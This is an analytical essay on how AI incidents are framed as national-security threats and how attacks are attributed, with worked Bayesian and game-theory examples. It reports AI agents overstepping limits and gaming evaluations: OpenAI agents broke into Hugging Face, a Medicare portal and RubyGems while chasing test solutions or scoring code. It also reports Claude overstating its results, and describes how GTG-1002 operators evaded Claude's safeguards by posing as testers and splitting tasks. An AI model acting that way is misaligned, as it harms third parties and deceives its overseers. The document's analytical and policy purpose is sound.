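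Futerman cites several examples of experts' influence, including the scientists who helped put the ozone hole and nuclear winter on the agenda, and the physicist Edward Teller, who helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the missile-defense debates of the 1980s. The atomic scientists who campaigned for international control are a less encouraging example, because their campaign failed even though they were prominent.

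Futerman also disputes that a country would use its lead to be more careful. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and officials who have justified a crash program as necessary for the nation's survival may find it hard to pause when the rival is a year behind. Expecting China to understand superintelligence well enough to race for it creates another tension. There is less of a race to win if China doesn't understand what is coming, but if it expects an American system to overcome its nuclear deterrent, it has a reason to attack before the system is finished.

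Futerman's argument about money is weaker. Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced systems to be enormously expensive, so Futerman suggests that without a national emergency, nobody would pay for them and the world would have more time. But private companies have strong commercial reasons to keep spending.

The deepest disagreement is about which danger is harder to deal with. Aschenbrenner thinks that people can learn to control superintelligence, perhaps in months if they have enough of a lead, and that a treaty with China would probably collapse. Someone who believes both has reason to fear China more than superintelligence. Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause with hardly any argument. Futerman also thinks an agreement might be easier than in 1946 because nobody has a superintelligence to give up yet. But he doesn't show that a pause is achievable either, and some readers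 replied that his framing wasn't a real alternative because it had no chance in Washington. Futerman answered that governments could still require safety tests and set technical standards through ordinary politics, without declaring an emergency on anyone's behalf.

### A partly informed government

In 2025 Futerman added that teaching a government about AI may be dangerous if it ends up with only a partial understanding. In his account, a government that knows little about superintelligence might still slow AI down because voters are worried about jobs, deepfakes and children's safety. A government that fully understands the danger might seek an agreement. Between the two is what he calls the "valley of doom," where a government understands how powerful superintelligence would be but sees China as the threat.

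Invented numbers can show how this might work. Let the value of a world where nobody builds superintelligence be 0, the value of building it first be 100, and the value of losing control of it be −1,000. A partly informed government puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent, so racing seems to be worth

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

It would rather race than have both countries stop. A fully informed government puts the chance at 20 percent and gets

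0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −120.

This government would prefer that both countries stop. But suppose the rival will build the system anyway, with the same 20 percent chance of losing control, and that living under a victorious rival is worth −100. Stopping alone is then worth 0.80 × (−100) − 0.20 × 1,000 = −280, which is worse than racing. So a government that knows the danger will want an agreement, but it may race anyway if it can't get one. The figures assume that racing does not make a loss of control more likely.

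Futerman's curve is a sketch with no data behind it. He admits that "awake," his word for an informed government, is a confused concept that mixes whether leaders know about superintelligence, how seriously they take it and what they consider the threat. The valley appears to exist only if governments learn about superintelligence's power before its danger. He also thought that talk in Washington of a race was still mostly about general technological competition, not yet about a struggle for survival.

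An incident could move a government into the valley or out of it. Futerman thinks a warning shot helps only if the public and politicians come to see increasingly advanced AI as the danger. If they blame China, terrorists or careless engineering, the warning shot may do harm by strengthening the argument, discussed in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, that the best defense is better AI. By this standard, if investigators describe the blackout as a fault in the utilities' software, the result may be better software but no slowdown in AI development. He adds that an incident can have the right effect without being good evidence of a larger danger, since nuclear accidents have often caused reactions far out of proportion to the risk. Like Elmore, he thinks people must prepare beforehand, and he considers the first days and weeks after an incident especially important.

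### Whether the framing does the work

Perhaps rivalry produces the national framing, so changing the words would change little. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that existing perceptions of threat made successful securitization possible, and that this securitization led to measures such as visa limits on Chinese AI researchers. Sears's theory allows for this, since the distribution of power is one of his three influences. Framing matters in its own right only if it changes what states do while the rivalry stays about the same.

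The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, but this may not be an example of rivals putting humanity ahead of national advantage. The United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw limited military use for germs. Both sides may have been giving up something they valued less. Rival states would find it harder to give up superintelligence if they believed it would decide the balance of power.

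The record is also too small to separate these explanations. If each of Sears's three influences is either favorable or unfavorable, there are 2³ = 8 combinations, and he studied only three cases in detail. The ten cases are not independent, since several concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Their classification can also be disputed. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to him, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. He also suggests that limits on missile defenses are an excellent example of great-power agreement. Nuclear winter is another doubtful success, because American security officials consistently treated it as implausible, as Futerman himself notes. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024)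 count every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change as a failure so far, and find existing explanations unconvincing.

Part of the argument is also true by definition. Futerman first wrote that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous, but Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response to the danger. When a reader objected, Futerman agreed that he had worded it poorly and called the definition slippery. He said the claim to test is that the national framing causes the failure. Sears's emphasis on agreement has a similar problem, because most of what he calls success is great powers agreeing to treat something as an existential threat requiring extraordinary action. A fair test would classify the framing from speeches and documents written before the decision, then measure the danger separately,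 for example by counting warheads. Until someone does this with more cases, Sears's work is better evidence that the two framings compete than that choosing one determines the result.

### Who speaks for humanity

The humanity framing has its own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether it would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Humanity can't vote, so someone has to speak on its behalf, and a claim to be saving everyone could justify powers that no national emergency would. Sears also raised this problem in correspondence that Belfield quotes, asking who defines "humanity" and for what purpose.

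An American who feared for the species could see the Baruch Plan's international authority over uranium as protection for everyone, but Moscow could see it as a way for the United States and its friends to control Soviet industry while the Americans kept their bombs. An AI agency with the power to inspect every large data center would face the same suspicion, especially if the few countries that already had advanced AI wrote its rules and exempted themselves.

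## Which AI incidents invite a national-security framing

Nobody knows who started the blackout, so officials can describe it as a fault, a crime or an attack. They would have less choice if investigators had traced it to an intrusion by a Chinese army unit, because few people in Washington would then call it an engineering fault.

### Four kinds of incident

A technological surprise is a rival's unexpected demonstration of a capability, such as the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. It need not harm anyone. People may blame their own leaders for falling behind, and the defense department, intelligence agencies and export-control officials can all claim a role in the response. Building more AI looks like the obvious remedy because the complaint is that the country has too little of it.

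When a state uses AI to attack another country, the victims can blame a foreign government if investigators can identify it. In the United States, the intelligence agencies and the military would share the response with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and services such as power and water. Officials can condemn the use of AI in the attack and still ask for more AI, because it may help defend against such attacks.

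When criminals or terrorists misuse an AI model, police and prosecutors take charge. They would blame the perpetrators, and perhaps also the company whose safeguards failed. Better AI might help defenders, but restricting access to the model is an equally obvious remedy. If a foreign government had paid or sheltered the perpetrators, officials could treat the crime as an act of that state.

When a country's own AI gets out of control, blame falls on the developer and whoever deployed the system, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A regulator, a court or a legislative committee might take charge. Building more powerful AI looks like a poor remedy for AI that its operators can't control, although a developer may reply that its next model will behave better.

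Investigators may need months to decide which kind of incident they have, and officials will usually have to say something before then.

### The LessWrong framework

The 2026 essay comparing the Ukrainian blackout with the Colonial Pipeline attack appeared on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in the dangers of advanced AI. It offers eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective limits on AI development.

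The incident must be likely, and timely, meaning that governments can still prevent something worse. It should be visceral enough to make an impression, sudden enough to create a shared moment and unexpected enough that people revise their beliefs. Attribution, in the essay's sense, requires people to believe that AI played a material part, whether or not it did. Backlash requires them to turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it. Someone must also have a legitimate, well-developed policy ready. The essay grades each criterion as pass, uncertain or fail, except for this last one, which it leaves ungraded because it depends mostly on preparation.

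Attribution more often means working out who or what caused an incident and saying so officially. The difference matters because people can accept that AI carried out most of an attack and still blame only the country that used it.

An AI-assisted pandemic fits the criteria on shock well, but those on attribution and backlash poorly. Scientists still can't agree on where COVID came from, or even the 1918 influenza, and a virus might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. An AI company's records could reveal the attacker's questions, but companies don't keep every conversation, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. Doctors would also use AI to fight the disease, which would give people a reason to want more AI.

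Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. The Maven Smart System, which helps American forces analyze sensor data, has an estimated 80,000 users. According to the essay, image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Officers who see such gains have little reason to oppose the technology, and they would want to stay ahead if a rival's forces made the same gains. Secrecy and gradual adoption also keep the public from noticing. Footage of armed robots confronting people would be frightening, but viewers might blame the manufacturer or the police. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 percent, which gives armies a strong reason to buy them.

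An attack on infrastructure easily passes the test of being visceral, and investigators may be able to tell that AI took part. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, code changed so quickly that AI assistance was evident. However, people may get used to a series of small attacks. According to the essay, most of the anger would probably turn into demand for AI that can defend networks, but a long enough disruption might convince people that AI defenses could not keep up with AI attacks.

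The essay predicts that people would blame a foreign adversary, but it assumes that the attack comes during a larger crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, when people have little energy to debate how companies develop AI. This is plausible but untested. After a blackout in a quiet year, people would have more time for that debate.

The backlash grade is also a weaker guide to racing than it seems, because an incident fails on backlash both when the public is indifferent and when the government starts a crash program.

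### Five features that should favor the framing

An official who wants to present an incident as a threat to the nation needs an enemy and a target the audience cares about. It helps if the audience can't easily check the story and already distrusts the accused. To turn the threat into an argument for faster AI development, the official also has to explain how more AI would help. These needs suggest five features to look for:

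1. Investigators or officials can point to a foreign actor.
2. The target is military or part of the infrastructure that people depend on.
3. The government or a company keeps important facts secret.
4. The two countries are already rivals.
5. The incident involves a capability that the victim's own side would want.

A LessWrong commenter guessed that if a company caught its model copying itself, security officials might see only a strange glitch that engineers had fixed, but that they would pay attention to a new weapon or a successful hack of critical infrastructure. This guess supports the second and fifth features.

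Secrecy is the least dependable of these features. It lets officials describe evidence that outsiders can't examine, but withholding evidence can make people suspicious, and an incident kept entirely secret has no public audience. A public incident with secret evidence is probably the most useful combination for someone trying to frame it as a national-security threat.

Rivalry with China may explain why Washington and Brasília would react differently to the same incident, but it doesn't help explain why Washington reacts to one incident and ignores another, since the rivalry is present in both cases. A capability the government wants matters mostly for what happens after people have accepted the threat. If hackers sent by a rival used AI to disable a city's old traffic lights, the government might blame the rival loudly and then simply replace the lights.

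### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the real incident that best fits the list. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it called GTG-1002 misused Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

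The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Claude found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. People approved the main steps, including the move from scanning to breaking in and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

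Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often overstated its results, listing passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign has all five features, though the second only partly, since most of the known types of target were private companies. Much of the evidence is secret. As The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out, Anthropic neither named the targets nor explained how it had identified the hackers. On the fifth feature, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that can be used in such attacks, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense.

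American legislators quickly presented the campaign as a national-security matter. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, calling the incident "consequential for U.S. homeland security" and noting that defenders needed the same AI abilities. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, had already said on television that "we should be using AI" in cyber defenses. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director that the campaign was part of an "emerging national security threat." They did not yet know whether the group had targeted any American agencies or contractors, and asked about this in the same letter.

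Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), went further in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, telling a Senate subcommittee that the campaign was "a harbinger, not an anomaly" and that the answer was better AI for defense. He recommended stricter controls on chip exports and wanted the United States and its allies to keep the largest lead they could. Anthropic's own product had carried out most of the attack, which the company was now using to argue for American dominance in AI. Export controls slow a rival rather than directly speeding up American development, but China could still respond with a larger effort of its own.

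The story also changed as officials repeated it. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company," but Anthropic had reported that the hackers used its product against other organizations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, later told the committee that nobody had infiltrated the company. The mistaken wording presents Anthropic as the victim of a foreign attack rather than the supplier of the tool, which changes the questions people ask the company.

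Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the December 17 hearing, spoke of "the next arms race" and said the purpose was not to slow innovation. He also told those present to forget politics because "this is about national security," according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that Democrats also regarded China as a threat, but used the point to criticize the administration. Shri Thanedar attacked President Trump for agreeing to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Bennie Thompson complained that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year.

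None of the proposals amounted to extraordinary measures. Thanedar wanted to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Graham asked for fast, confidential channels for sharing it, and Ogles suggested that his subcommittee might form a working group with industry, Axios reported. The committee's announcement also mentioned a bill to create a task force on Chinese state hackers, led by CISA and the FBI, but the House had already passed a version of it in its previous term. Trump's decision on chips went against what Chhabra had asked for.

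Others drew lessons that had little to do with China. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. His response fits the argument of *Preparing for a warning shot* that pauses and mandatory oversight may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into passing rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run.

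Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was unfamiliar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence." Some Western security specialists doubted the report for other reasons. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont criticized its lack of transparency and the absence of technical traces that other defenders could look for. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it a "marketing stunt," according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* mentions a suspicion that the disclosure was meant to promote a story about an AI race between the United States and China. Most of these critics questioned how much the AI had done and how new that was, and the members of Congress who cited the report seem not to have shared their doubts.

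Novelty may have mattered as much as any of the five features. Anthropic had already said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. The House committee's letter doesn't mention that case and relies on the November report, in which Anthropic claimed the campaign was the first of its kind. By September 2026, such disclosures had become routine. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 codes like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's misuse report from that month. If a similar campaign now drew less attention in Congress, the five features could not explain the difference.

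### Applying the list to other cases

The table applies four of the features to each case from an American point of view. It leaves out rivalry, which would be the same in every row. All cases after GTG-1002 are hypothetical, and their entries are judgments.

| Incident | Foreign actor | Military or infrastructure target | Secret facts | Capability the US would want | National-security framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
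| GTG-1002 | Chinese state, according to Anthropic | In part | Targets and evidence | Yes, especially for defense | Strong, as happened |
| Rival unveils a far stronger model | Yes | No | How the rival built it | Yes | Strong |
| Rival steals the weights of an American model | Yes, if investigators trace it | Usually a private company | Probably most of them | The US already has it | Strong, with an emphasis on guarding companies |
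| Unknown intruder causes a blackout | Only suspected | Yes | Probably many | Yes | Strong if officials blame a rival |
| AI-assisted pandemic of unknown origin | Only suspected | The whole population | Perhaps laboratory records | For vaccines and detection | Uncertain |
| Foreign gang uses AI to extort hospitals | Yes, but no state | Yes | Few | For defense | Weak or moderate |
| Retailer's AI agent deletes its customer records | No | No | Few | No | Very weak |

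A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A theft would immediately shorten the American lead, even though it would reveal no new capability to the United States. Officials could respond by tightening security at the companies, which tends to slow research, or by hurrying to rebuild the lead. They might talk about a theft the way Chhabra complained about distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He described distillation as a way for Chinese companies to extract American trade secrets and stay close behind, though it doesn't copy the weights.

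The pandemic could speed up AI development without any national-security framing. Even if nobody could tell who had released the virus, a government might fund better AI for designing vaccines, much like in the scenario in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. The uncertainty could also encourage accusations against a rival, which would be hard to disprove while the virus's origin was unknown.

### Two hard cases

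Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company escapes its operators' control and spreads through American hospital networks. The incident has a foreign source, an infrastructure target and probably heavy secrecy, so by the list's criteria, it should invite a strong national-security framing. But nobody in China intended it. An American official could compare it to an attack or to pollution drifting across a border, and stopping the agent might require the Chinese company's help. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted China's cooperation when they imagined a rogue agent. Accusing Beijing of an attack would be difficult if it handed over technical records within days, but the accusation would seem more credible if it denied everything. The framing therefore also depends on whether people believe the harm was intentional and how the other government behaves afterward, and the list includes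 neither.

It may also be hard to tell who is running a model, even when its origin is certain. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, release models that anyone can download. If an American criminal were running the escaped agent on American computers, the claim that "a Chinese AI attacked our hospitals" would be correct about where the model was made but badly misleading about who was running it.

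Suppose an American company loses control of its own model during a test, and the model gets into military networks that everyone had thought secure. This could become a national-security matter even though it involves no foreign actor and so, judging by the list, seems likely to start a debate about safety rules. The military would want to know how the model did it, and the government would have good reasons to keep the method secret. Officials could restrict the model's public release while giving the armed forces access to it. They could also argue that China would soon find the same method. In public, the company might describe the incident as a fault that its engineers had fixed.

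This case suggests that an AI incident can sometimes invite a national-security framing without a foreign attacker, if it involves a capability that a state wants and that state already has a rival. The process would also look more like the bureaucratic routines the Paris School describes than like a president's speech.

### Predictions that could be checked

A researcher could collect AI incidents and ask one group to rate each for the five features, using only what was known in the first few days. A second group, without seeing those ratings, would read official statements from the following month and record whether they treated the incident as a fault, a crime or a national threat. Among incidents that did similar harm, officials should describe a national threat more often when investigators had named a foreign state. If officials talked about China just as much after control failures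 at American companies, the foreign actor would matter less than the list suggests.

Cases where the blame changes would provide a sharper test. If investigators first suspect a state and later find that criminals were responsible, the national-security language should fade. If it continues, officials were probably relying on the rivalry or had other reasons for wanting the measures. The fifth feature separately implies that incidents revealing a capability the government wants should be followed by spending on AI development, while other foreign attacks should be followed mainly by spending on repairs and defenses.

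For now, the evidence is very thin. GTG-1002 has every feature at least in part, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered, and a list written after reading about the campaign will naturally fit it. The targets were in several countries, so comparing those countries' reactions would help isolate the effect of rivalry. But Anthropic didn't publish the targets' names, so outside researchers don't know which governments' reactions to compare.

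## Blaming a hostile state for an ambiguous incident

On the second day of the blackout, reporters ask the president who did it. Attribution is the technical and political work of answering them. Engineers and intelligence analysts trace the intrusion from the utilities' computers back to whoever launched it. Political leaders decide whether to name someone, how sure to sound and what to do next.

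Tracing an intrusion is slow because intruders usually work through computers they have taken over in other countries, reuse one another's software and delete records. An analyst may need only hours to find the server that sent the commands, but months to learn who was renting it. Linking that person to a government may depend on an informant or an intercepted call that officials don't want to reveal.

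Leaders often can't wait for an investigation to finish. They may have to decide whether to retaliate while analysts are still collecting hard drives, and if they say nothing, newspapers and allies will guess who was responsible. A government may also keep quiet when it is nearly sure, because naming a culprit creates pressure to punish it. An accusation can come long before the evidence is complete or long after, so outsiders can infer little from its timing about how good the evidence is.

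### Four older alarms

On February 15, 1898, the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor, killing more than 260 of its crew. Spain ruled Cuba and was fighting rebels whom many Americans supported. Spain proposed a joint investigation, but the United States refused, so each country held its own. The Spanish investigators argued that the explosion had started inside the ship, because nobody had seen a column of water or found dead fish. In March, an American naval court concluded that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, but said it could not establish who was responsible. Much of the press had already blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April.

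An American board examined the wreck in 1911 and again favored an explosion from outside the ship. In 1976, a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded instead that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ammunition stored next to it. The cause remains disputed, but nobody has produced good evidence that the Spanish government planted a mine. The explosion wasn't the only reason for the war, since many in Congress already wanted to intervene in Cuba.

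A century later, in February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and because some of the connections ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The FBI, which called the case Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions within weeks to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had coached them. Investigators found the teenagers before anyone retaliated for the intrusions.

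Attackers can also plant false clues to mislead investigators. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. A hidden record of the tools used to build it matched a program that analysts associated with North Korean hackers, and other fragments resembled code from groups linked to China. In March, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the hidden record did not fit the rest of the program and had probably been copied there as a false clue. American officials had already told *The Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. Russia denied involvement.

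The shortest of these alarms, on January 25, 1995, lasted only minutes. Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews detected what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Aides activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could authorize a nuclear strike. The crews soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached them. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, which made a surprise attack seem unlikely.

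These four cases show how much a government's guess about who caused an incident depends on what else is happening at the time. They can't show how often governments guess wrong, because people remember them for the fact that something went wrong or nearly did.

### Who broke into Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but didn't know which model was behind them. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no safeguards. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

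Both suggestions assumed that an outsider had chosen a model and used it to attack Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) referred to a "threat actor," the security industry's term for a hostile person or group. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported days of speculation about an external AI agent. Hugging Face did not accuse any country. The only Chinese model it mentioned was one it had used to analyze the attack after the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

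The technical report OpenAI published in August describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same event. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began investigating an alert about their own systems. The next day, they found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

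Until then, neither company had enough evidence to identify the culprit alone. Hugging Face had a record of the attack but no access to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI had evidence of misbehaving agents but had not connected it with the attack. As two American companies on good terms, they could share what they knew within a day. If a Chinese developer's agents had broken into an American power company, the two sides might have taken much longer to share such evidence, or never shared it at all.

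On August 26, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment alongside OpenAI's report. OpenAI's report established that its agents had carried out the intrusion during a cybersecurity test and said that nobody had intended the attack. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored them worked. OpenAI also acknowledged missing earlier signs. On June 27, for example, staff had investigated a security alert and advised that the test could continue.

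### Intrusions without a known author

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the access to early morning on June 19 in Australia, still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

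OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after reviewing records of earlier training and tests. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on September 19.

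The first notice took almost twelve weeks to reach the government, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and provide a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay. He also said Australia would examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

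Suppose Australian analysts had noticed the intrusion in July. They would have seen someone fail to get into one government health agency and then break into another, as a foreign spy might. OpenAI apparently had not yet found the intrusion, so nobody could have told the analysts what had really happened.

Something like this happened in May, when hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups. Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described an attack aimed at the library's engineers. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio* reported that people working on the case assumed humans were behind it. The packages collected information from British local government websites, which could have suggested espionage if the information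 had not already been public.

On September 11, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the packages to OpenAI's agents. The researchers, from the nonprofit Nightingale Collective, had no access to OpenAI's records and worked mainly from the packages. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author fields, which alone is weak evidence because anyone could have typed it to frame OpenAI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote on his blog that he was more impressed by the similarity to agents on a disused German wiki, which OpenAI had already acknowledged were its own. Both sets of agents had looked for similar files using similar tricks. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. Two people cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* said OpenAI's employees had learned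 this only from the outside researchers.

### What happens when one explanation is missing

Investigators of the blackout could use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of three explanations as they learn more. The numbers here are invented. At first, the investigators think there is a 60 percent chance that a hostile state was responsible, 35 percent that criminals were, and 5 percent that an AI system had escaped its operators. They then learn that the intruder took thousands of actions in a few hours, demanded no money and made little effort to hide.

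For each explanation, they estimate how likely this evidence would be if the explanation were true. They multiply that estimate by the explanation's starting probability, then divide each product by the sum of the three products, 0.2375.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of this evidence if true | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 76% |
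| Criminals | 35% | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 7% |
| Escaped AI | 5% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 17% |

The evidence fits an escaped AI best, and the probability of that explanation more than triples. But the probability that the state was responsible also rises, from 60 to 76 percent, because the evidence makes criminals a much less likely explanation.

Now suppose nobody thinks of an escaped AI. With only two explanations left, the probability that a state was responsible is

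0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.0175) ≈ 0.91.

The investigators would report being 91 percent sure instead of 76 percent, even though nobody had faked or misread any evidence. Hugging Face's first guesses were incomplete in a similar way, because neither included the possibility of an AI company's own test.

The starting probabilities matter as much as the missing explanation. After the incidents of 2026, an investigator might reasonably start by giving a state a 50 percent chance of being responsible, criminals 30 percent and an escaped AI 20 percent. The same evidence then puts the escaped AI slightly ahead, at 49 percent to the state's 46. During a confrontation over Taiwan, the same investigator might start with a state at 90 percent, and could be right to, since states have more reason to attack during a crisis. But an AI could also escape by accident during the confrontation, and the escape would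 be much harder to recognize.

Confidence of 76 percent may be enough for a government to disconnect suspicious equipment or warn its allies, but justifying a military strike would require far more.

### A malfunction as a cover story

Accepting claims of an accident too readily is also dangerous. If states accept "our AI escaped" as an excuse, a rival could attack, express regret and avoid retaliation. States have disguised attacks before. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world. It demanded payment to unlock files, like criminal ransomware, but paying could not recover them. In February 2018, the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility.

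A rival's claim that its AI malfunctioned is weak evidence by itself, because an innocent government and a guilty one could both make it. In the invented example, the products 0.18 and 0.04 make a state attack 4.5 times as likely as an escaped AI. If an innocent government would claim a malfunction 90 percent of the time and a guilty one 60 percent, investigators who hear the claim should still think a state attack is three times as likely as an escaped AI. They would learn more if the rival did something a guilty government would avoid, such as letting outsiders examine the system.

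Records of an agent's instructions can also mislead investigators. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators told Anthropic's agent that they were testing defenses. An investigator who saw only those instructions might have concluded that the agent had gone too far while doing legitimate work.

A real malfunction can still be someone's fault. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing the Hugging Face attack as an AI acting on its own deflected some of the blame from OpenAI, whose staff had decided to switch off safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, thought that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI had carried out the attack by itself. Both can be right, because an AI can act on its own after people carelessly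 remove its safeguards. A government whose laboratory let a dangerous system escape might likewise owe compensation and better safeguards without having attacked anyone, so investigators should assess carelessness separately from intent.

### What would make attribution better

Detailed logs of what AI agents do would have helped in all three OpenAI cases, provided somebody looked at them. According to Information Age, OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of training and test runs, more than anyone could read. An intruder with enough access can also alter the logs, so a developer would need to keep copies that its agents cannot reach. Logs may contain customers' private data or trade secrets, and a rival state will hesitate to share records that reveal how its best models work.

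**Identifiers for AI agents.** A developer could require each of its agents to show websites a code, like a license plate, that the developer could trace to a particular model, customer or test. If the Medicare portal's records had contained such a code, Australian investigators could have contacted OpenAI as soon as they noticed the intrusion. But a hostile operator would remove the code or copy someone else's. Even if a developer added the codes to all traffic leaving its network through the usual exit, it would miss an agent that left by another route. Some people also use AI agents for private matters and would object to being traceable across the internet.

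Outside researchers found the RubyGems connection before OpenAI's staff did, and another independent researcher found signs that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as May. But outsiders usually need a company's permission to see its internal records. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposes giving a government agency the legal power to investigate, modeled on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to make the case that it did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened that case would count as an incident, and the agency could then examine the model and require changes at every relevant company.

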